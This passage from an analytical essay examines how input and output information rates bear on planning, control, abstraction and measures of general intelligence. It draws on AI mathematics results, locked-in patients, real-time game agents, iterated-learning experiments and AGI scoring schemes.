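With no information, the sorter can only guess. The first half-bit raises its accuracy by 40 percentage points, the last raises it by seven, and anything beyond two bits adds nothing. Arumugam and colleagues' survey describes the same pattern in more complicated problems. At very low rates the best policies are close to random, and as the rate rises they gradually approach the policy that always takes the best action. Reaching these figures takes clever coding, as it did with the temperature readings. If the one bit only indicates whether a parcel belongs to the first two kinds or the last two, the sorter is right just half the time. Getting close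 to 81% requires a code that describes many parcels together.

The calculation leaves out how hard it is to work out the right action. Suppose each parcel has a chess puzzle on it instead of a label, and the solution determines the chute. A sorter who solves every puzzle may need hours for each parcel, but the mutual information is still two bits and the score is still 100%. If the sorter faces the same puzzle every day, the mutual information is zero, because the action can't carry information about a situation that never varies, even though solving the puzzle for the first time may take a year.

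Researchers in this tradition use the rate to model limited thinking as well as limited senses. That is reasonable for the effort of telling situations apart, but it doesn't cover the effort of working out what to do in each one, because a limit on *I*(*S*;*A*) restricts how finely actions can fit situations, not how much computation comes before them.

### Mathematics from short prompts

Recent AI results in mathematics show how much computation can achieve with short messages. In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid motion can break down. After a smooth start, the fluid's speed can grow without limit if a suitable smooth force acts on it. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the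 problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens of output.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the resulting paper has 166 pages. If a page holds about 1,000 tokens, the agents wrote nearly 800,000 tokens for each token in the paper. At four characters per token and one bit per character, the paper contains about 660,000 bits, an average output of two bits per second over the 88 hours. Mathematics is probably less predictable than ordinary English, but even at five bits per character the rate would only match an expert typist's.

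The agents' input included more than the problem statement. They could read a stored copy of the internet and run programs. OpenAI's researchers also gave them the system's solution to a related problem, passed each group's most useful ideas to the others, and switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

Whether a message counts as internal depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The 2.7 million messages were internal to the group, but for a single agent, its colleagues' messages were input and its own were output. The agents' written reasoning was also internal, and it needed a high rate. At ten bits per second, one writer would take about 1,650 years to write 130 billion tokens. The result therefore shows that a planner can manage with a narrow channel to the outside world, but not that narrow internal channels would be enough.

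A month later OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, which are a simpler kind of evidence. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, without messages between agents or most of the human guidance. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) very roughly estimates this as 1 to 20 million tokens per result. A prompt of a few hundred tokens would be thousands of times smaller.

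One paper in the collection proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI says that this result needed more than the standard procedure. The proof takes 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues note that stating the result takes only nine lines in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The statement is short because it uses a definition of the zeta function, the central object in the conjecture, from Lean's standard library. A reader without the library would need a much longer message. Similarly, the AI could make sense of short prompts because it had already been trained on a vast amount of text.

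These results show that low rates were enough for some very hard problems. Nobody varied the rate, so we can't tell whether higher rates would have helped. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, and the model made no reported progress on roughly nine out of ten. Some of those may need more computation or better ideas, and the model might have solved others with a hint from a specialist, which is a form of input.

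Some answers are long, so a slow output channel can delay them by years after the planner has found them. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length in Lean as about 17 million lines. If a line has 40 characters at one bit each, sending the proof would take more than two years at ten bits per second, but about a second at a billion bits per second.

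### Planning by people who can barely move

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many can communicate only by moving their eyes or blinking. The cause is often a stroke in the brainstem. The late stages of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, can have a similar effect. If planning required a normal output rate, these people should lose the ability to plan.

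The best-known case is Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor who had a stroke in 1995 and could afterwards move little except his left eyelid. He wrote a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the right letter. An average word took about two minutes. At five characters per word and one bit per character, that is

$$\frac{5 \text{ bits}}{120 \text{ seconds}} \approx 0.04 \text{ bits per second}$$

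or less than a two-hundredth of an expert typist's rate. Bauby composed and revised the passages in his head before dictating them, which is planning in the full sense. A single gifted writer can't show what is typical, but he does show that planning a book is possible at this rate.

Tests on larger numbers of people are harder to interpret. *Screening for Cognitive Function in Complete Immobility Using Brain–Machine Interfaces* reviews the evidence on ALS. About half of patients have some cognitive deficit, usually a mild one in a single area, and 5 to 15% have frontotemporal dementia, which damages the parts of the brain involved in planning and language. The deficits can affect verbal fluency, verbal memory and executive function, which includes planning. Some studies found no decline in thinking as paralysis advances, while others found one, perhaps only in certain patients, such as those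 whose disease began in the muscles for speech and swallowing. Repeated testing can also hide a decline, because people improve with practice.

The half of people with ALS who have no deficit aren't good evidence that planning survives paralysis, because the figures include many people who can still speak or use their hands. The deficits in the other half aren't good evidence that paralysis impairs planning either, because the disease itself can damage the brain areas responsible. Testing this requires comparing people with similar brain damage and different output rates.

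Most of the earlier studies also used tests that weren't adapted to paralysis. If a test counts how many animals someone can name in a minute, a person who speaks slowly will get a low score however well they think. The Edinburgh screening test for ALS improves on this by letting people speak or write their answers. If they can do neither, the tester can use eye tracking or an interface that reads brain signals.

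A tester can also ask questions that require less output. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves discs of different sizes from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, the shortest solution takes seven moves. Instead of having someone make the moves, a tester could ask for the smallest number needed and offer eight possible answers. Choosing one takes three bits, which even Bauby could have sent in a few minutes at most, and finding the right one still requires planning.

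A low output rate can also harm planning indirectly. Most people can multiply two five-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads, because the paper holds the intermediate results. Someone who can't write has to keep a plan in working memory or dictate notes very slowly.

Bauby had also spent more than 40 years moving, speaking and writing before his stroke, and he could still see and hear. He was using planning skills he already had. His case can't show whether a child who had never been able to act on the world would develop them, or what would happen to an adult whose input was as slow as Bauby's output.

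### When the situation changes during the thinking

A planner with a slow channel or a slow processor will take longer to solve a chess puzzle in a newspaper, but its solution will be just as good because the puzzle doesn't change in the meantime. In traffic, the cars move while the planner works, and a perfect plan for their positions ten seconds ago may be worse than no plan.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose that at each step a planner has a 10% chance of finding a good plan if it hasn't found one yet, and that there is a 5% chance that the situation changes and makes the whole effort worthless. If the planner decides in advance to act after *k* steps, its chance of success is

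$$(1 - 0.9^k) \times 0.95^k$$

With more thinking, the planner is more likely to find a good plan, but the plan is less likely to still apply. The chance of success is highest after 11 steps, at 39%. After 50 steps the planner almost certainly has a good plan, but the chance that it still applies is under 8%. If the situation has only a 1% chance of changing at each step, the planner should think for 23 steps and will succeed 72% of the time. If the situation never changes, the chance of success approaches 100% as the planner thinks longer.

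A planner that could think twice as fast would also do better. In the original example, it should act after eight steps and would succeed 54% of the time. Having newer information about the situation when it acts would help too, but only if the planner could adjust its plan quickly enough.

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested this with language models in three simple video games. The game moved on one step each time the model had written a set number of tokens, whereas most tests of AI agents stop the game until the model responds. If the model hadn't chosen an action by then, the game applied a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

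The study compared two types of agent. A reactive agent thinks briefly and acts at every step. A planning agent can think for several steps before carrying out a sequence of actions. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the three games, with 32 runs of each agent in each setting. At medium difficulty, the planning agent scored 0.92 when it could write 32,000 tokens per step and 0.05 when it could write 4,000. The reactive agent's score hardly depended on the time available, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

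In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards food without hitting anything. The planning agent worked out a route from the snake's position when the agent started planning. The snake kept moving in the meantime, so following that route drove it into a wall. The reactive agent had up-to-date information but went straight for the nearest food and trapped itself a few steps later.

The agent that ran both kinds of thinking at once did best. One model planned continuously while another chose each action, using the latest state of the game and whatever the planner had written so far. This agent scored 0.58 under the greatest time pressure and 0.50 on the hardest games. People and robots use similar fast and slow loops for steering and balance.

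The planning agent failed at Snake because it thought too slowly for the game and took in no new information while it was thinking. The channel wasn't the limit, since choosing one of four directions takes at most two bits, whether the agent has 32,000 tokens of thinking time or 4,000. More input per second would not have helped without a way to revise the plan. The models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, are old by the standards of late 2026. A faster model could finish its plan before the snake had moved far, but a faster game would bring the problem back.

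### Facts that thinking can't supply

The rate of input matters again when the planner lacks information that it can't deduce. If a prize is behind one of eight doors, even a superintelligent planner with no other information has only a one-in-eight chance of picking the right door. Identifying it takes three bits, or three yes-or-no answers. Planning can make each answer more informative. "Is it behind door 1?" yields 0.54 bits on average, because the answer is usually no, while "Is it behind one of doors 1 to 4?" yields a full bit. After one question, a player using either approach finds the prize a quarter of the time, because the player who asks about four doors still has to guess among four. A player who keeps halving the remaining doors does better from the second question on, and is certain of the prize after the third.

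Memory is valuable when information is hidden, because what is out of sight now may have been visible earlier. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Roy Fox, 2016) distinguishes agents that respond only to the latest observation from agents that remember. The best agent without memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best one with it. For example, a driver who forgets a "road closed ahead" sign once it is out of sight will miss the turn-off and carry on to the barrier.

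Fox also describes a trap for agents that can attend to only part of what they see. Information that an agent ignores can't affect its plan, and the agent has no reason to attend to information that its plan doesn't use. A commuter who always takes the same road has no use for traffic reports, and without the reports has no reason to take another road. Each habit is the best response to the other, even if changing both would save half an hour a day. With a higher input rate, the commuter could hear the reports without attending less to anything else, and might discover the better road. So a low rate can lead to a poor plan even when the channel could have carried the information needed for a good one.

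Sometimes an agent has to learn the rules of its environment before it can plan at all. Arumugam and colleagues' survey includes a formula for an agent that can learn only *R* bits about those rules and therefore plans with a simplified model. Over *K* attempts of *H* steps each, the average reward that it loses per attempt, compared with the best possible policy, is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma R}{K}} + 2(H+1)\sqrt{D(R)}$$

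where Γ is a constant and *D*(*R*) measures how much the best *R*-bit model misjudges the value of actions. The first term is the price of learning, and it shrinks with practice. If Γ is 1 and the model has 100 bits, this term is 1 after 100 attempts and 0.1 after 10,000. The second term is the price of simplifying, and no amount of practice reduces it. A larger *R* raises the first term and lowers the second, so a crude model may be the better choice for an agent that has only a few attempts. The formula gives an upper limit on the loss, and an actual agent may lose much less.

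Experiments in the physical world can be slower still. An apple breeder who crosses two trees may wait five years or more for the seedlings to bear fruit. Planting a thousand seedlings instead of ten gives the breeder far more information per harvest, but no sooner. If each cross depends on how the previous generation's apples taste, four generations take at least 20 years. A very capable planner could choose better crosses and need fewer generations, or find a genetic test that predicts taste from a leaf. Without such a shortcut, the breeder must still wait for fruit, however fast the planner thinks or exchanges data with the orchard.

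## Whether a narrow channel helps or hurts abstraction

Abstraction means keeping what many cases share and dropping the rest. The number three, for example, is what three apples have in common with three knocks on a door. Finding a rule that covers new cases takes abstraction. An apple breeder who notices that every sweet seedling had the same grandparent has found a rule that also applies to trees nobody has planted yet.

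Abstraction involves dropping information, so a narrow channel might help by pushing a system to keep only what matters. But it could also remove the cases the system needs to compare.

A wide channel makes abstraction more necessary, as Xiu Li explains in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* with the mathematics of shared birthdays. To learn what usually follows a situation, an agent has to meet that situation more than once. If there are *N* equally likely observations and the agent makes *T* of them, the chance that at least two are identical is about

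$$1 - e^{-T^2/2N}$$

An agent that receives random observations from a set of 1,000 has an even chance of seeing a repeat after about 38. But a black-and-white picture of 16 × 16 pixels has 2<sup>256</sup> possible versions, and an agent that saw a billion random ones would almost certainly never see a repeat. Real pictures aren't random, but a camera still hardly ever records exactly the same image of a door twice. To learn that doors open, an agent has to treat many different images as the same thing. Li goes further and concludes that any agent with limited memory, computing and bandwidth must use discrete symbols that it can combine. The argument about repeats doesn't establish that, because an agent could group its observations without sharp boundaries between the groups.

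### Lawrence's embodiment factor

The best-known argument for a narrow channel comes from *Living Together*, by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. Lawrence calls the ratio of a system's computing power to its communication bandwidth its embodiment factor. A desktop computer of 2017 did about 10 billion operations per second and could send a billion bits per second, so its factor was around 10. For a person, Lawrence uses a billion billion operations per second, a rough estimate of what it would take to simulate a brain. Dividing that by 100 bits per second for talking or reading gives a factor of 10<sup>16</sup>. Using Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second would raise it to 10<sup>17</sup>, a small change compared with the gap between a person and a computer.

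People can therefore share only a tiny part of what they think. Lawrence argues that each person has to build a rich model of the world, including models of other people, to decide what is worth saying and to make sense of the little that others say. In a scene that the playwright Beau Willimon described to Lawrence, someone comes home to find their partner sitting in silence and goes to make the partner's favourite hot drink. When the kettle boils, the partner bursts into tears, realising that the other already knows about a death in the family. The sound of the kettle carries very little information, but the partner can understand what it means because the couple know each other well.

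Computers can send each other their data. Lawrence thinks the AI of 2017 could do without such models because it had fast access to so much data, and that it was wasteful and brittle as a result. AlphaGo had played over 30 million games of Go before it faced the champion Lee Sedol, more than anyone could play in a lifetime.

This plausibly explains why people are good at modelling one another, but it is less convincing as an account of abstraction in general, because people and computers differ in many other ways. A high embodiment factor also isn't enough by itself. A 2017 desktop computer that could output only one digit a week would have a factor about a fifth of a person's, whatever program it was running.

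### The abstraction barrier

*From AGI to ASI*, by Tim Genewein and colleagues, discusses a later version of Lawrence's argument. They allow that a narrow channel could, to some degree, be an advantage of biological systems. A machine that doesn't need coarse abstractions might never learn to form them, or might form finer ones unlike ours. Training on human data does seem to teach models to reason with human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is enough.

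They relate this doubt to the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis of their co-author Alexander Lerchner that AI systems trained mainly on what people have written and made may be unable to go beyond the concepts in that material. He reasons that computation alone can't discover a basic new concept, because some agent that experiences the world first has to connect symbols to reality.

Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

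The barrier depends on what the training data contains, not on how fast it arrives. The suggested remedy would need a wider channel than text, because a system would have to form concepts from raw sensor data and test them by acting on the world. Those tests could go no faster than chemical reactions and living organisms allow, so progress might slow to the pace of experimental science. Large groups of AI systems might still outperform people, even if no single system got past the barrier.

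The thought experiment is weak evidence for the barrier, though. No scholar in 1650 could have reasoned from the books of the day to general relativity either. Physicists developed the theory after more than two centuries of new observations and new mathematics. If the imaginary model failed, it might be because it lacked those observations rather than because it couldn't form concepts. A fairer test would also give the model telescope readings and plenty of time.

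### Languages that pass through a bottleneck

Some researchers have narrowed a channel to see whether abstraction follows. They usually look for a compositional language, in which the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, gives the example "cyan pentagon", a phrase few people have met but anyone who knows both words can understand. Such a language expresses colour separately from shape.

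In an iterated learning experiment, each person learns from what the previous person produced. Kirby describes a simple version with Monica Tamariz, in which the first person copied an abstract drawing and each later person copied the previous copy. The copies stayed as complex as the original when people could see the drawing as they copied it, but became simpler and simpler when they had to draw from memory.

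Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, passed invented languages from one participant to the next. The first participant learned random strings of syllables for 27 scenes, which combined three colours, three shapes and three movements. Each participant studied the words for about half of the scenes and then named all 27, and the next participant learned from those answers. After ten participants, the languages were much easier to learn, but they weren't compositional. Most of the words had disappeared, and one language had only two left. A word might cover everything that moved in a certain way, whatever its colour or shape. This is a kind of abstraction, but it loses distinctions that a speaker may need.

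*Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) therefore gave people a reason to keep the distinctions. Pairs of participants learned words for 12 pictures (three shapes with four textures each), then took turns naming a picture so that their partner could pick it out. The languages passed from pair to pair became compositional. For example, the beginning of a word might indicate the shape and the end the texture. When the same pair played throughout, so that nobody new had to learn the language, the language kept an unrelated word for each picture. So in these experiments structure needed both newcomers who had to learn the language and a reason to tell the pictures apart.

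The researchers found the same pattern in a simulation whose agents had only a general preference for simple descriptions, so the participants' knowledge of a compositional language may not explain the result. Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, also found that reusable parts emerged when people merely recalled meaningless sequences.

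Computer models make it easier to vary the width of the bottleneck. *Spatial community structure impedes language amalgamation in a population-based iterated learning model* (Sains, Houghton and Bullock, 2023) represents meanings and signals as strings of eight bits, so there are 256 possible meanings. With 20 examples per generation, the language never became stable. With 50, it became fully compositional, with each bit of the signal standing for one bit of the meaning. With 2,000, it scored only 0.83 for compositionality, on a scale from 0.5 to 1.

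A pupil who sees fifty examples can't memorise 256 separate pairs but can work out eight rules. With 2,000 examples, the pupil can memorise nearly every pair, so an unstructured language can survive. In this model, then, abstraction peaks at a medium width.

Other models have no such peak. In *An iterated learning model of language change* (Bunyan, Bullock and Houghton, 2024), pupils also practise by themselves, turning a meaning into a signal and the signal back into a meaning. They developed a compositional language even when the teacher showed them all 256 pairs. The practice seems to push them towards a structured language. They also have to generalise in the early generations, because they don't fully learn their teacher's language.

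Bunyan and colleagues also looked for the number of examples that produced a good language soonest. Their fitted line gives about 72 for eight-bit meanings and 114 for twelve-bit meanings, although there are 16 times as many twelve-bit meanings. The number of examples a pupil needs therefore grows with the number of rules in the language, not the number of meanings it can express.

In all these experiments, the bottleneck is the total number of examples, regardless of how quickly they arrive. The language improves over the generations, but the bottleneck doesn't make the simulated pupils who learn it any better at abstraction, and they all start out equally ignorant.

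### Shorter messages can favour arbitrary codes

Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019) show in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* that limiting the length of each message can have the opposite effect. In their example, two agents talk about five shapes in five colours. If they number the 25 combinations arbitrarily, a message takes five bits. A compositional code takes three bits for the shape and three for the colour, or six in all, so a narrow channel favours the arbitrary code. But the arbitrary code has 25 entries to remember and the compositional code has only ten, so a small memory favours the compositional code.

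Their experiment used a larger version of this task. One neural network received six features, each with ten possible values, and sent them to another network in a message of 19 to 25 bits. There are a million combinations, so even the most compact code needs 20 bits. A compositional code needs four bits for each feature, or 24 in total.

A wider channel helped in this experiment. No pair of networks succeeded with 20 bits or fewer. In the main series, at 22 bits or more, pairs with more than about 366,000 parameters nearly always learned the whole language. Perfectly compositional codes appeared only at 24 bits, when the channel had room for them.

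Resnick and colleagues expected large networks to memorise their examples instead of finding the structure. A few did, including one that got every training example right and every unfamiliar combination wrong. But this remained rare even at 1.5 million parameters, so the experiment found a lower limit on network size but no upper limit. Structure also helped across a range of channel capacities in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020), where new listeners mostly learned the more compositional languages faster.

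### What a few video frames can reveal

The simulated pupils with 20 examples failed because too many languages fitted those examples. Scientists face the same problem. Suppose that mushrooms differ in three yes-or-no features, which makes eight kinds, and that any of the kinds may be poisonous. There are then 256 possible rules for which kinds are poisonous. Testing a kind halves the number of possible rules, so eight are left after five tests. For each untested kind, four of those rules class it as poisonous and four as safe. Thinking harder won't help without a further assumption, such as that simple rules are more likely to be true.

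Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to learn a great deal from very little input. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, a brilliant future humanity receives pictures from another universe through flickering stars, at one bit per second. Each picture takes about seven weeks to arrive, and ten years pass before the next one starts. After a few pictures, people have worked out much of the other universe's physics. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the time it saw the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

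titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, disputed this in 2023. titotal accepts that the first few frames would reveal a lot, perhaps including that the apple is a solid object in three-dimensional space and that it is speeding up. But later frames would add less and less. Steady acceleration also fits many other explanations. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force.

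A video of two falling apples would seem to be evidence against Newton's theory of gravity, because the apples fall side by side and don't visibly move towards each other. In empty space, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder than they pull on each other. To measure this pull, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment with massive balls and shield it from the wind. titotal adds that both pictures in the post, an apple and some grass, were computer graphics made without using general relativity.

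Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate thinking of a theory from having reason to believe it. Suppose that theory A takes *k* more bits to state than theory B. If we weight theories by simplicity, as the Legg-Hutter measure weights environments, the odds in favour of A after seeing some data are

$$2^{-k} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid A)}{P(\text{data} \mid B)}$$

If *k* is 20 and each independent measurement is twice as likely under A as under B, the two theories are equally probable after 20 measurements. If the theories predict the same video, each frame is equally likely under both, so even a billion frames won't change the odds. Yudkowsky could be right that a powerful enough mind would think of general relativity very early, but titotal is right that the apple video couldn't give such a mind much reason to prefer general relativity to Newton's theory.

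Time doesn't appear in this formula. Twenty good measurements support the same conclusion whether they arrive in a second or over 20 years, as long as the learner remembers them and the rule hasn't changed. The channel in Yudkowsky's story is ten times slower than Zheng and Meister's estimate for human behaviour, and people make up for it with decades of thought. A faster channel wouldn't help them if it carried useless data, as in titotal's example of a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on.

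The rate does matter if the pattern is fast. Someone who received only hourly weather reports couldn't learn from them that thunder follows lightning by a few seconds. The rate also matters when nobody knows in advance which details will be important, because a narrow channel may remove the detail that all the cases share before anyone has compared them.

### What people born blind know about appearance

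People who have been blind from birth lack one of the widest input channels. The psychologists Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked 20 of them, along with sighted people, to compare animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups largely agreed about everything except colour.

This is surprising because colour is the easiest of these to describe in words. If the blind participants had relied mainly on remembered descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Instead, they seem to have reasoned from the kind of animal. For example, they might infer that a bat has the skin texture of a mammal and the shape of a bird.

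In a second study, Kim, Bedny and colleagues (2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. They also made similar predictions about objects the researchers had invented.

The blind participants' general understanding of colour had evidently survived the loss of vision better than their knowledge of individual facts. This is good evidence that abstractions can pass through a narrow channel, but not that a narrow channel produces them, since they were no better at abstraction than the sighted participants. The blind participants had also learned a lot from talking with sighted people, whose language already divides the world into useful categories.

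### Do fast readers that prove theorems refute Lawrence?

Current AI systems can read several books in seconds, and some have solved famous problems in mathematics. This counts against the strongest version of Lawrence's argument, that deep abstraction requires a narrow channel.

Narrow channels may still have led people to develop abstractions that the models then inherited, since people wrote most of the text these systems learned from, and wrote it slowly. But in that case a system can use human abstractions, and prove new things with them, without a narrow channel of its own. The mathematical results provide less evidence about the abstraction barrier, because a proof can be new without containing a new basic concept. A computer can also check a proof without any sensors, whereas checking a theory in physics requires them.

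The models also can store only a small fraction of their training text, a bottleneck that Lawrence's ratio leaves out. The small models tested by Morris and colleagues began to generalise only when they ran out of storage. Limited storage could therefore encourage abstraction even in a system with very fast input, much as a small memory favoured the compositional code for coloured shapes.

These systems may not have a low embodiment factor. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for every token does about 200 billion operations per token. At four bits per token, that is 50 billion operations per bit of text, compared with Lawrence's figure of 10 for a desktop computer. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote nearly 800,000 tokens for each token of the final paper. If they used a model of that size, they did about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per bit of the paper, which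 is four times Lawrence's figure for a person. However, Lawrence divides by the channel's capacity rather than the amount it actually carries, and a data centre's connections could have carried far more. By his definition the agents' factor is much lower, but that evidently didn't prevent them from finding the proof.

Lawrence's observation that machines need more data than people still seems to hold. If each character carries one bit, the training text of the 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention contained nearly 2,000 times as much information as a person would absorb in a century at 10 bits per second. Channel width is only one possible reason, since people also start with a brain shaped by evolution and receive sensory information not included in the 10 bits per second.

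A direct test would train identical networks on the same examples, limit their messages to different lengths, and count how many cases each network needed to learn an unfamiliar concept. The experiment by Resnick and colleagues comes close, but it tested new combinations of familiar features, which is much easier than finding a feature that nobody has named.

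## Whether and when a threshold is reached once there are several components

Perception, control, memory, planning and abstraction respond to the information rate in different ways, so no single curve can show what a faster or slower channel does to intelligence. Mohanty accepts that components differ in this way but still proposes one threshold, $T_h$. To see whether a single threshold survives, we can give each component *i* its own function:

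$$s_i = f_i(R_{in}, R_{out}, d, C, S)$$

The score $s_i$ depends on the input rate, the output rate, the delay *d*, the computing speed *C* and the storage *S*. Mohanty's *B* reflects only the smaller of the sensing and acting capacities, so two systems with the same *B* can have very different scores.

### Four ways a component can respond

If everything except the rate stays fixed, each function becomes a curve. The components examined so far give four shapes.

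| Effect of a higher rate | Example | Is there a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Control becomes possible above a minimum rate | Balancing a pole | Yes, at the minimum rate |
| The score keeps rising, but each extra bit helps less | Recognising images | Only if the task demands a fixed accuracy |
| The same total arrives sooner | Long-term memory | Only if there is a deadline, or if knowledge fades or goes out of date |
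| The score rises and then falls | Simulated languages | Possibly two, one on each side of the peak |

With a delay, the deadline sets the threshold. Learning the same amount in half the time takes twice the rate.

If the curve has a peak, a rate can be too high as well as too low. The evidence for this shape is the weakest, because the simulations behind it varied the number of examples rather than the bits per second.

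The curve relating one component to input and output rates can combine several shapes. Control has a hard minimum rate, above which further increases bring diminishing returns. Planning can barely depend on these rates when the problem doesn't change.

A component's threshold also depends on the other inputs. Suppose the error of the object that drifts when pushed must never exceed 3.2 units. With a delay of one step, one bit per step is enough. With a delay of three steps, the controller needs three bits per step, and with a delay of four, no rate is enough. A threshold in bits per second therefore means little unless the delay, computing speed and storage are also given.

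### How the combining rule moves the threshold

Even if we knew every curve exactly, we would still need a rule for combining the scores to define a threshold for intelligence as a whole. The scores in this table are invented.

| Bits per second | Perception | Control | Planning | Abstraction | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
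| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.825 | 0.6 |

Suppose a system counts as intelligent enough if it scores 0.65. It reaches this target at 100 bits per second whether the score is the average of its components or the minimum. At 1,000, the average still meets the target, but the minimum misses it because abstraction has fallen to 0.6. An engineer who wanted the highest average would choose the fastest channel, and one who wanted the highest minimum would choose the middle one.

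The minimum avoids the problem of arbitrary weights, but it depends heavily on which components are on the list. If abstraction were left off, the minimum at 1,000 bits per second would be 0.8, and the fastest channel would be best by both rules. Taking the minimum also requires scores to be comparable across components, so that 0.7 in perception is worse than 0.8 in planning.

A system that could ignore unneeded bits might avoid the conflict. If it used all 1,000 bits per second for perception but formed its abstractions from a small selection of them, it might keep its abstraction score of 0.8. Its minimum score would then be 0.8 and its average 0.875. Keeping that abstraction score would be harder if the fast input had already shaped what the system learned.

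### Averages and weak components in published scores

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to combine scores of this kind. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten components, each worth ten points, come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which builds on Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities.

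| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues list results for only these two models on the project's website. Both are far behind the best models of late 2026, but the table still shows what different combining rules do.

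Input and output rates matter mainly in the speed component, which includes reading, writing, reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. A system that did everything perfectly but very slowly would lose the ten points for speed and a few more, for example for awkward pauses in conversation, but could still score well over 80%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or motors. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the score could miss most of the effect of a low output rate on a robot.

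The total also treats points in all components as equal. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed and zero for memory storage, and doubts that it would be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

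Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the average with a family of rules:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent *p* sets how far strong components can make up for weak ones. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. As *p* goes to negative infinity, it approaches the minimum. Fourati considers the minimum impractical because it changes only when the weakest component improves, and instead proposes averaging $M_p$ over all *p* from −1 to 1.

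By this measure GPT-5 falls to 24% and GPT-4 to 7%. (Fourati gives GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58%, one point more than in the table.) GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and reports 16%. That figure matches a replacement of one millionth of full marks. A replacement of one thousandth would raise it to 31%.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to progress on the weakest component. Fourati considers a hypothetical model that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary average would be three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55% instead of 16%. Someone who watched only the geometric mean might think that the model had passed a major threshold, even though the average had barely changed.

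The same choice comes up inside each component. GPT-5's score of 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is a weighted average of its scores on five abilities, including a zero for working out an unstated rule from feedback. The weighted geometric mean of the five scores, again with a tiny number in place of the zero, is 19%.

To support the stricter measure, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human-level ability aren't on the same scale. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

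### Profiles without a total

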